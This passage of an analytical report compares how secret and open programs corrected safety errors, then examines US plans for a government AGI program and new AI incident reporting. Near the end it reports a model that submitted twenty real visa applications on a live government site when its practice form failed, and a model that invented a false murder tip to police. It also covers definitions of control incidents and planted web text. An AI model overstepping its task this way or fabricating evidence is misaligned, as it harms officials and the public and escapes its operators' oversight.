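The Pentagon suspended the shipments and put the Army's surgeon general in charge of biological safety across its laboratories. New federal rules in 2017 required every registered laboratory to validate its methods for killing pathogens, test the results and keep certificates. The GAO reported that the Pentagon had carried out 18 of the 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation by March 2018.

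### What the law keeps out of public records

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control of select agents and limited what the public could learn about them. A 2002 law exempts several kinds of record from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government documents:

- registration and transfer records that show who holds which pathogen
- details of security measures at particular sites
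- every notification of a theft, loss or release
- parts of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or its pathogens, if officials decide that disclosure would endanger the public

The first two exemptions protect information that a thief could use, but the third covers entire accident reports, even when a summary would not help one. A resident therefore cannot use a federal records request to learn how often a nearby laboratory has reported a release, though the laboratory may choose to disclose the number.

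Congress gets national totals instead. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) says the law requires an annual account of the number and nature of these notifications. Judicial Watch, an activist group, obtained the 2021 report through a records request. An earlier report by HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, counted 83 notifications from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Investigators confirmed five releases and no thefts or losses. Dugway's live shipments had begun by then, but no one had noticed them, so those figures could not have included them.

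The regulators started publishing a fuller annual report in June 2016, a year after the Dugway discovery. The CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) said the report was meant to improve public understanding. The newest edition in the agency's July 2026 list, published in September 2025, covers 2024. It gives national figures on thefts, losses and releases, and on the program's own work. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports, for example, that it denied 18 people access to these pathogens and contacted 26 laboratories and other registered sites during emergencies such as severe weather, none of which needed help. Because the report does not identify the laboratories involved, readers can follow national trends but cannot tell whether one laboratory keeps making the same mistake.

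### Two shutdowns at Fort Detrick

In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's main biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick to stop work on select agents. The Frederick News-Post made the order public in August. Williams reports in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* that, according to a spokesperson, no disease-causing material had been found outside authorized areas. Inspectors had found problems with wastewater treatment and with staff not following procedures, but the CDC at first declined to explain its decision, citing national security. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) reported that the CDC lifted the last restrictions in March 2020. Because the CDC had the power to stop the work, it forced a correction in about eight months, which Sandia's engineers could not do in fifteen years with the SRAM-A missile.

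The Integrated Research Facility, next to the Army's laboratory, belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. It is one of the few places in North America equipped for the most dangerous viruses. On April 29, 2025, the health department halted research there. An official confirmed the pause to Fox News. The network's unnamed source described repeated safety incidents and said one worker had deliberately punctured another's protective gear. Baltimore Fishbowl reported that local officials had received no notice.

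In a letter released by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) on March 18, nearly a year later, three Maryland legislators were still asking what the FBI had found about an incident on March 10, 2025, whether the laboratory had changed any safety procedures, and when the stand-down had officially ended. A local radio report by Gibson described the laboratory as largely inactive. The department was also reorganizing it and reportedly moving money away from biodefense. Without a public account of the incident, outsiders cannot judge whether the shutdown corrected a serious flaw, punished one person's misconduct at great cost, or served some other purpose.

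The clearest sign of recovery is in committee minutes, which NIH has required research institutions to post since June 2025. On June 3, 2026, the NIH (2026) biosafety committee approved new work there at the highest level of containment, subject to a further federal review. According to the minutes, the building could not yet support animal research at the second-highest level. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's biosafety rules, which had focused on genetically engineered material, to all biohazards. The public had until October 19 to comment.

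## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Sixteen of the errors described so far have a warning from which to measure the correction lag. Windscale and Sverdlovsk are excluded because neither has a clear one.

| Safety error | What was secret | First credible warning | Full fix | Lag | What forced it | Did the lesson spread and last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium solution at Oak Ridge | The whole project | Segrè's wartime visit | Before large amounts arrived | Months | Los Alamos would not vouch for the plant | Spread within the project, but Oak Ridge had an accident in 1958 |
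| Hand experiments at Los Alamos | Designs, most accident details | August 1945 | May 1946 | 9 months | A second death | Reached Oak Ridge |
| Older nuclear weapons | Designs, accident record | November 1974 | Mid-1990s | About 20 years | Publicity, then retirements | New bombs had the remedy from 1977 |
| Flammable boxes at Rocky Flats | The plant's work | September 1957 | After May 1969 | Over 11 years | A second fire | Unclear |
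| Flooding in US submarines | Designs | Early 1962 | After May 1968 | Over 6 years | Loss of *Thresher* | Fleetwide, though standards had slipped by 1984 |
| Refueling of Soviet submarines | Designs, accidents | February 1965 | Not by August 1985 | Over 20 years | Unknown | Workers broke the rule meant to prevent it |
| K-219's missile tubes | Designs, accidents | 1973 | Never | 13 years, until it sank | Nothing | No |
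| RBMK shutdown system | Designs, accidents | May 1976 | Late 1980s | At least 11 years | Chernobyl | Reached the other RBMKs |
| Soyuz crews without suits | Designs, failures | Mid-1960s | September 1973 | About 8 years | Three deaths | Lasted |
| Emergency reactor cooling | Little | 1967 | December 1973 | About 6 years | Public hearings | Covered licensed power reactors |
| Misleading water level before Three Mile Island | Company memoranda | November 1977 | Spring 1979 | 1.5 years | Partial meltdown | Led to INPO |
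| Fire in Apollo's cabin | Little | 1964 | October 1968 | About 4 years | Three deaths | Lasted |
| Shuttle booster seals | Company memoranda | 1977 | September 1988 | About 11 years | Seven deaths | The joints held, but old habits returned |
| Shuttle foam | Little | June 1983 | July 2005 | 22 years | Seven deaths | Inspections lasted to the final flight |
| Live anthrax from the CDC | Little | 2006 | After June 2014 | At least 8 years | A possible exposure | Did not reach Dugway in time |
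| Live anthrax from Dugway | Some accident reports | 2007 | After May 2015 | At least 8 years | An outside laboratory's test | New national rules in 2017 |

The nine errors in secret programs took a median of about 11 years to correct, and the seven in mostly open programs took a median of 8. The Soviet cases account for that difference, as the median for the five American secret cases is a little over six years. The ranges overlap almost completely, from months to more than 20 years in secret programs and from a year and a half to 22 years in mostly open ones. Several figures are only minimums, and one more case could move either median by years.

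### Choosing the first warning

NASA flew a corrected shuttle joint about 11 years after Marshall engineers began raising objections in 1977, almost seven years after the first burned ring in November 1981, and about three years after Roger Boisjoly warned about the seals in his famous memorandum of July 1985. The table counts from 1977 because those objections were already specific and came from experts.

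The starting date is harder to choose for nuclear weapons. In March 1968 Carl Walske set safety limits that nobody could show the older bombs met, and counting from then, the correction took about 27 years. But Sandia had no complete remedy until 1972, and Glenn Fowler's letter listing the weapons that needed it came in November 1974. Counting from the letter, the correction took about 20 years. The 1974 date is fairer to the officials who received the letter, but the 1968 date better measures how long people lived with the hazard.

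Measured lags in secret programs are also more likely to be underestimates, because the earliest warnings may stay hidden. Tom Brumleve's 1967 memorandum at Sandia survived in a single copy, while the Challenger investigators could read years of NASA's and Thiokol's papers.

### Two secret submarine fleets

Comparing American and Soviet submarines is close to a natural experiment because both navies classified their designs. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, reviewed 61 reported events and kept the credible ones, of which 5 were American and 35 Soviet or Russian. By 1994 American naval reactors had run for about 3,600 reactor-years and Soviet ones for about 7,700, so the Soviet rate per reactor-year was about three times as high. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors, so the rate per submarine was perhaps six times as high. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better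 at avoiding publicity.

Sinkings are harder to hide than leaks, so the record of them is probably more complete. By 1994, two American and three Soviet nuclear submarines had sunk during operations and stayed on the bottom, similar rates given the sizes of the fleets. Both American losses came in the 1960s, and neither submarine had been through SUBSAFE certification. The Soviet losses came later, in 1970, 1986 and 1989. With so few sinkings, this pattern could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if only the American navy had corrected its safety errors.

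The same error caused two refueling accidents on Soviet submarines. In February 1965 workers at Severodvinsk, in northern Russia, lifted a reactor lid too high with the control rods still attached, which pulled the rods out of the core and started a chain reaction. In August 1985 workers near Vladivostok, on the Pacific coast, lifted another lid with the rods attached, and the steam explosion killed ten people. By then regulations required workers to detach the rods first, but the navy had no reliable way to prevent the error.

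StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2013) reports that Soviet accident investigators had noted many such flaws but that secrecy kept the navy from acting on them. Its sources are unnamed naval officers who read the archives in the 1990s. The comparison shows that classified designs can't be the whole explanation, but the fleets differed in too many other ways for it to show how much harm came from hiding accidents.

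### A secret shuttle flight and the open ones

STS-27, the secret shuttle flight of December 1988, had the same agency, staff and type of vehicle as the open flights. The average shuttle returned with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Atlantis returned from STS-27 with about five times as many dents and almost ten times as many large ones. The astronaut Mike Mullane, quoted by AmericaSpace, recalled that the damage ran toward the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, beyond the camera's view. Foam later broke a panel of that kind on Columbia, so Mission Control had good reason to want clear pictures of Atlantis, but encryption reduced their quality.

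After landing, though, the secret flight was investigated more thoroughly than several open ones. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that when a 19-inch piece of foam came off the tank in June 1983, NASA closed the matter by repairing the tiles and never recorded a correction of the cause. In 1992 foam caused the largest single area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another decided that the foam loss was not a safety issue.

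This pair gives fairly good evidence that secrecy during a flight can lead to a worse decision, but much weaker evidence about the effects of secrecy afterward, because STS-27 was only the second flight after Challenger, when managers were unusually alert, and the damage was too severe to ignore. The debris also came from a booster rather than the tank.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two halves

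The same Atomic Energy commissioners ran secret weapons factories and licensed commercial reactors in public. NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* traces the split to two laws. The 1946 act stressed secrecy and gave the government a near monopoly on atomic technology, and a 1954 law opened the way for private reactors. Outsiders could question experts under oath about reactor licensing, and the commission tightened its rules on emergency cooling before any reactor melted for lack of it. They had no way to question anyone about Rocky Flats, one of the weapons factories, and the flammable boxes there burned a second time.

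The secret and public halves of the commission's work differed in more than openness. The commission owned the factories and needed their plutonium, whereas a delay at a commercial reactor mostly cost other people money. In 1961 it also placed its licensing staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners, and two years later it moved them to a separate building. That independence was not enough by itself, since the licensing staff's internal doubts about emergency cooling came out only at the hearings.

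### Dissenters, outsiders and other operators

Dissent worked without publicity when the dissenters could withhold something that managers needed. Los Alamos would not vouch for the Oak Ridge plant unless the Army explained the danger to its engineers, and Robert Peurifoy would not sign for new bombs without the safety devices. Hanford's radiation specialists won longer cooling times by persuasion, but persuasion did not work for the Kurchatov Institute in 1976 or for the shuttle engineers on two occasions. Joseph Kelly's proposal before Three Mile Island also failed, even though it would have cost almost nothing.

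Outside reviewers with security clearances judged dangers about as well as public reviewers did, but had more trouble getting anyone to act. Gordon Moe's classified review condemned the handling of the SRAM-A missile in 1988, and little happened until newspapers reported the problem in 1990. Publicity did not always help; it made little difference when NASA's advisory panel warned in 1985 against treating the shuttle as routine. The CDC got quicker results at Fort Detrick in 2019 because it could order the laboratory to stop work.

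Public disclosure seldom led to the discovery of a flaw, because insiders usually knew first. Most of the exceptions involved hazards that had spread beyond the site, such as the plutonium outside Rocky Flats and Dugway's nerve agent. Disclosure also did little to help engineers fix flaws. The secret Soviet space program repaired Soyuz after its 1967 crash about as quickly as NASA repaired Apollo. Disclosure seems to have mattered most in the decision to act on a known flaw, as with emergency cooling and the SRAM-A.

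A safety lesson spreads when the people who run similar equipment are told about it, whether or not the public hears. The American military has recently struggled to do this with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in the GAO testimony *Osprey Aircraft* that the office managing the aircraft had not passed on its earlier findings about risks in the rotor gearbox. The three services held no joint conference on emergency procedures from 2020 until May 2025. A Marine officer described relying on "underground" sharing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

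In June 2025 the Osprey office still had 28 unresolved risk assessments with a median age of about nine years, not counting general hazards such as bird strikes. Moldafsky lists shifting budgets, poor communication and difficult engineering among the reasons, but not classification. More than six months after the crash, lawmakers were still waiting for documents about the gearbox, as Copp (2024) reported in *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*.

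### Rival explanations

Within the United States, whether a program had an independent technical authority explains the differences better than secrecy does. The Navy was far more secretive than NASA, but it gave its submarine engineers power over waivers, while NASA left that power with the shuttle program. Peurifoy's veto covered new bombs but not old ones, which got the safety devices years later. But Naval Reactors built its record without giving its safety section a special veto.

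All four Soviet lags in the table are eight years or longer, which suggests that the type of government matters, but democratic governments were as slow to fix the older bombs and the shuttle's foam. Democratic governments also did not always tell people living nearby about a danger. British officials stopped milk sales within days of the Windscale fire, while families near Hanford waited about forty years to learn about the iodine.

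Schedule pressure appears in nearly every account of an accident in these programs. Investigators look for it after a disaster but rarely after a safe flight, so it probably seems more decisive than it was. The Manhattan Project worked under extreme pressure and still corrected the safety errors at Oak Ridge within months, while the CDC's anthrax laboratory had no launch date to meet and left its error uncorrected for eight years.

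The most discouraging explanation, that organizations act only after a disaster, fits 11 of the 16 cases. In those, the correction came after a serious accident or had not come even then. The two anthrax laboratories acted after mistakes that happened to make nobody ill. Only the Oak Ridge, older bomb and emergency cooling programs corrected the error before the accident people feared. Two of those three programs were secret and one was public.

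### Protecting the reporter without hiding the hazard

One argument against openness is that people may report more mistakes if they know the reports will stay confidential, and civil aviation offers the best test of it. In October 1974 an incident on a United Airlines flight foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but only people inside United learned of the incident. The crash investigation revealed how little safety information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in May 1975. In April 1976 it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licenses.

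NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may telephone the sender with questions. They remove everything that identifies the person, return a strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database, and the analysts send warnings about urgent hazards to people who can fix them. Pilots have a strong reason to take part. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for an unintentional violation if the pilot:

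- reports it within ten days
- has no other violation in the previous five years
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and the event did not reveal a lack of competence

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Growing air traffic, online filing and the wish for immunity all contributed, so the increase does not measure candor precisely. Still, aviation workers would be unlikely to volunteer more than 100,000 reports a year if their names were attached.

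Confidential reports do not help if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the independent board that investigates transport accidents, faults both the FAA and the Army in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) for failing to share and analyze safety data. More than 15,200 air separation incidents had occurred since 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The board also heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers discouraged reports because reports made the facility look bad.

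Before the 2025 helicopter and jet collision in Washington, DC, the airport and its traffic were highly public and aviation had confidential reporting, yet a safety flaw stayed in place. "For years, no one listened," said Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, in *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (Kime, 2026). *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Army's own investigation put more weight on two broken radio transmissions that kept details from the helicopter crew. In July 2026, Homendy was still pressing for action on the board's 50 recommendations in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026).

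The American military protects witnesses by investigating a serious crash twice. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains that a safety board may promise witnesses confidentiality. The board writes a factual section and a privileged section, which contains the confidential testimony and the board's deliberations. A separate legal board receives only the factual section and includes all of it in a public report. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet, witnesses in civilian NTSB investigations get no such privilege, and the relevant parts of their statements become public.

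Both systems disclose hazards while protecting the people involved. ASRS publishes what happened without identifying who made the mistake, and the Air Force publishes the facts but withholds the testimony. The law on dangerous pathogens is much less selective, because it exempts whole accident reports from records requests. One drawback of the Air Force's system is that its rules restrict the privileged section to the Air Force. An Air Force officer told the Osprey auditors that lawyers and delays made accident investigations "a can of worms", and that crews depended on friends in other units.

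### The crash report in *United States v. Reynolds*

Officials who withhold an accident report often say that it would reveal military secrets. Outsiders can rarely check this claim, but in one famous case they eventually could. On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three of the dead sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report contained information about the plane's secret mission and equipment.

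In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the government in *Reynolds* without reading the report. Fisher (2007) identifies the case as the first in which the court recognized the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a trial on security grounds.

The Air Force later declassified the report, and a victim's relative obtained it around 2000. According to the families' petition, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press summarized, the report attributed the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and the secret project played no part in the crash. The families argued that the Air Force had lied to the courts, but in 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case. The Reporters Committee's *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005) reports that the judges found an "obviously reasonable" way to read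 the Air Force's statements as true, even though the declassified papers revealed no military secrets.

The judges were deciding whether the Air Force had committed fraud, a narrower question than whether it needed to withhold the whole report. Details of a front-line bomber may also have seemed more sensitive in 1948 than half a century later. But the causes of the crash were separate from the secret equipment, so the Air Force could probably have released an account of the causes and withheld the rest. A statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254* now allows something similar, letting the military release information about an aircraft accident before the final report if this would not harm the investigation or national security.

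Other accident files contained real secrets. The plan for Hanford's Green Run would have revealed to the Soviet Union how the Air Force hoped to detect its plutonium plants, and the *Thresher* inquiry discussed how deep American submarines could dive. Elsewhere the secrecy protected much less. American intelligence already had reports of the Mayak explosion, so secrecy mostly kept it from Soviet citizens, and a later minister said the withheld Windscale papers added nothing about the causes of the fire. In most of these programs, the immediate cause of the accident was ordinary, such as a valve, a pipe joint or a missing procedure, and investigators could often have described it without revealing a weapon's design.

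### What sixteen chosen cases can support

Eleven of the 16 corrections came only after an accident, but this cannot be taken as a general rate, because historians know about these errors only through investigations, which usually followed accidents. Engineers may have quietly corrected hundreds of other faults that no inquiry recorded. The Columbia investigators had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the tank's ramp happened on Columbia's flights, so they wondered whether something was wrong with that shuttle. They then found that usable pictures existed for 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30, and concluded that the apparent pattern probably came from the difference in photo coverage.

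The best-supported finding is that people repeat errors when nobody tells them about accidents with similar equipment. Cases from several technologies and two very different governments support it. In the RBMK case, one can trace how a ministry kept the Leningrad findings from the engineers who needed them. Giving safety staff the power to refuse also has good support, though the successful examples are few and people chose to study them partly because they succeeded.

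The evidence that publicity forces decisions is weaker. It depends mainly on the SRAM-A and the emergency cooling hearings, and in both cases officials had other reasons to act. The least certain question is whether classifying a design, by itself, slows correction. The American cases are slight evidence against this, but only five of them were secret. Records of the faults that the US Navy found and fixed in its reactors without an accident would be a much better test, but most are still classified.

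## Plans for a government AGI program and how secret it would be

As of early December 2026, the US government had not announced any program to build AGI. Private companies make the most capable models, and the government buys and tests them and, since October, has demanded reports of misbehavior by the models. A secret federal program could exist, but a large one would be hard to hide because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city uses. Several people have proposed a federal AGI program, but they disagree about how much of it to classify.

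### A commission's recommendation and a science platform

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

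The recommendation was only a few sentences long and did not specify what the program would classify or who would judge its safety. Critics objected that the commission had little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI. The commission can only advise Congress, which has not created the program.

A year later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission. It is a platform for scientific research, not the program the commission wanted, though the order describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is supposed to connect its supercomputers with the government's scientific data and with automated laboratories, then train models for science and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. It had to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors,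 and to show the platform working on at least one of them within 270 days.

AGI is not among the mission's goals. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor does not need general abilities such as drafting contracts or running a company. Some of the work will still be secret, because outside partners must follow classification and export rules and the department vets the platform's users. The department also still judges its own safety at the nuclear weapons plants.

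### An evaluation framework that the public cannot read

The government has already built some secrecy into how it examines private models. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it gives the government a 30-day preview of these models and that companies take part voluntarily. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, name the people who had seen it or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that some lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy that week as "ad-hoc".

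The government has good reasons to classify the tests. A company that knew the questions could train its model on them, and a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon might reveal part of how to make it. Whether to classify the thresholds is harder to decide, because a rival could learn from them which abilities worry the government, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed easily, barely or not at all. Security is a poor explanation for withholding the rest, since officials had not classified it, and so the companies under examination could read a draft of rules that independent researchers could not see.

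### The accord and the task force

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

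Trump also signed an order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone and does not change existing AI regulations. A federal office with "Super Intelligence" in its title is therefore not necessarily trying to build AGI.

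One such body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump announced it on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

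### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

By then the task force had its first case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it.

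It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic notified the State Department on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications and said that none of its systems were compromised. The next day, Anthropic published a report on several incidents without naming the outside systems involved.

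Another of those incidents began on July 18. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, on a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms.

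The tip did little damage because it was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The police still criticized Anthropic for taking about two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company found the tip in late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police a week or two later, in early October. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between finding the tip and telling the police.

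The police and the State Department had the evidence all along but had no reason to suspect that a machine had sent it. Company staff found the problem first, as insiders did in most of the nuclear and space cases. The public learned of it when Anthropic published its report, within about two weeks of finding the tip.

Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Like the depth limits the Navy set after *Thresher* sank, this restriction gave those who wanted it lifted a reason to finish the repair. Anthropic had revised its testing process by December 5, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the revision covers every affected test, the correction lag was at most about ten weeks from the discovery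 of the tip.

### What companies have to report

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Officials called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan found no penalty or means of enforcement in their statement. The task force's leaders later warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the reporting system.

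A reporting rule needs a definition of an incident. One appeared on October 16 in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the government's standards, electronic intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies. It distinguishes two kinds of event:

- In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The actions must compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight.
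- A control near miss does not become an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker plants text on a web page that tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so the trick does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system is the source of the problem.

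The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, since the operator meant the model to use a practice form. If the model had opened the live form but crashed before submitting it, that would probably have been a near miss. The police tip is less clear, because the model's task was to do things on web pages and nobody had forbidden it to submit forms. The agencies include "implicit" policies in their definition, and a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case is surely one. A company that wanted to report as little as possible could still argue that the tip was not a control incident.

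Near misses are more common than accidents but often go unrecorded, as on the Navy's carriers. The new guidance recommends that companies treat comparable events as worth studying. It lists three voluntary reporting practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) also summarizes these practices.

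The task force and the agencies also cover somewhat different events. Hoefer notes that the task force is concerned with breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other incidents, while the agencies concentrate on models that cross a boundary on their own. The task force addressed its demand to companies, so the demand would not cover a government-run program unless officials chose to include it.

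Hoefer also sees a conflict between candor and liability. A good report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from the software company Emergent. This resembles the immunity that aviation regulators offer pilots, but NASA also puts many of the pilots' reports in a public database. Federal plans for sharing AI reports are less advanced. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

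### A Pentagon office with fewer names on its website

On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office's existing programs would continue uninterrupted. The office supplies AI tools to the armed forces, including the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps officers command operations.

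Earlier versions of the office's website named more of its officials, but by late November the leadership page listed only the head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, acknowledged that new teams reorganize but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

The gaps may be temporary, because the office was still changing its website and an anonymous source suggested that several senior jobs were vacant. There is no sign that anyone classified the missing names. But an engineer, a soldier or a member of Congress who notices a fault needs to know whom to tell. At Sandia, even people who knew the system well had trouble getting a warning to someone who would act on it.

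### The argument from espionage

The most influential case for a secret AGI program is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI. He predicted that the government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that its core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. His argument starts with the risk of theft. A spy who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, gets much of the result of an expensive project. A rival who learns the research methods can train a similar model. Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could not withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and that only the government could provide the vetting, isolated computers and guarded buildings the work would need.

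He also connected secrecy to safety. If the United States is two years ahead of its rivals, it can spend several months on a safety problem and still be ahead. If a rival steals the weights, the United States loses its lead and the time for safety work. This is a stronger argument than the usual reasons for hiding an accident report, but it assumes that managers would use the time for safety, and the Air Force's long delay with the SRAM-A missile is a reason to doubt that.

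For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists in intelligence, special operations and data centers. They concluded that American AI laboratories were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. Many data center parts come from China, and attackers could disable an expensive site cheaply. Strong security is hard to add to a finished data center, so the Harrises want the government to plan for it before a project begins. They also want checks on whoever would command the finished AI system.

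Theft is a real danger, and copying a model's weights is much easier than building a uranium plant from stolen blueprints. The risk of theft justifies protecting weights and some research methods, but not, by itself, hiding what a system can do or how it has failed. Secrecy also works imperfectly, and the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos.

A government could also take over AI companies without classifying most of their work. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues for public ownership because he does not trust wealthy owners with a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. His concern is who controls AI, and a secret program would give voters little more say than they have now. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026)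 opposes central control altogether. Thierer argues that people call for it in every major technological revolution, always in the name of safety, security or jobs.

### The argument for more people checking the work

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would make a disaster more likely. He expects AI to take over much of AI research, perhaps while the strongest systems remain inside one organization. If the organization keeps this secret, only a small group will know what the systems can do. Few of them will be experts in keeping AI under human control, and all of them will be under the same pressure to finish. They may convince themselves that a system is safe, and the scientists who could find the mistake will not know there is anything to check. The group would also hold a great deal of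 power, which its members could use for themselves.

Kokotajlo wants developers to tell the public how capable their best internal systems are and what goals they are trying to train into those systems. He also wants them to publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He does not want them to release the weights, but outside scientists could criticize these arguments without having the systems.

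Under Kokotajlo's proposal, many more people would review a safety calculation about AI than reviewed the Los Alamos calculation about igniting the atmosphere. But rivals who learned that a system could do something would know it was possible, and might speed up their own work. A detailed safety case may also reveal training methods or show an attacker which safeguards to defeat. Developers would have to remove some details, and they would be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too. Outsiders with security clearances could check what was removed, though they might struggle to get anyone to act on what they found.

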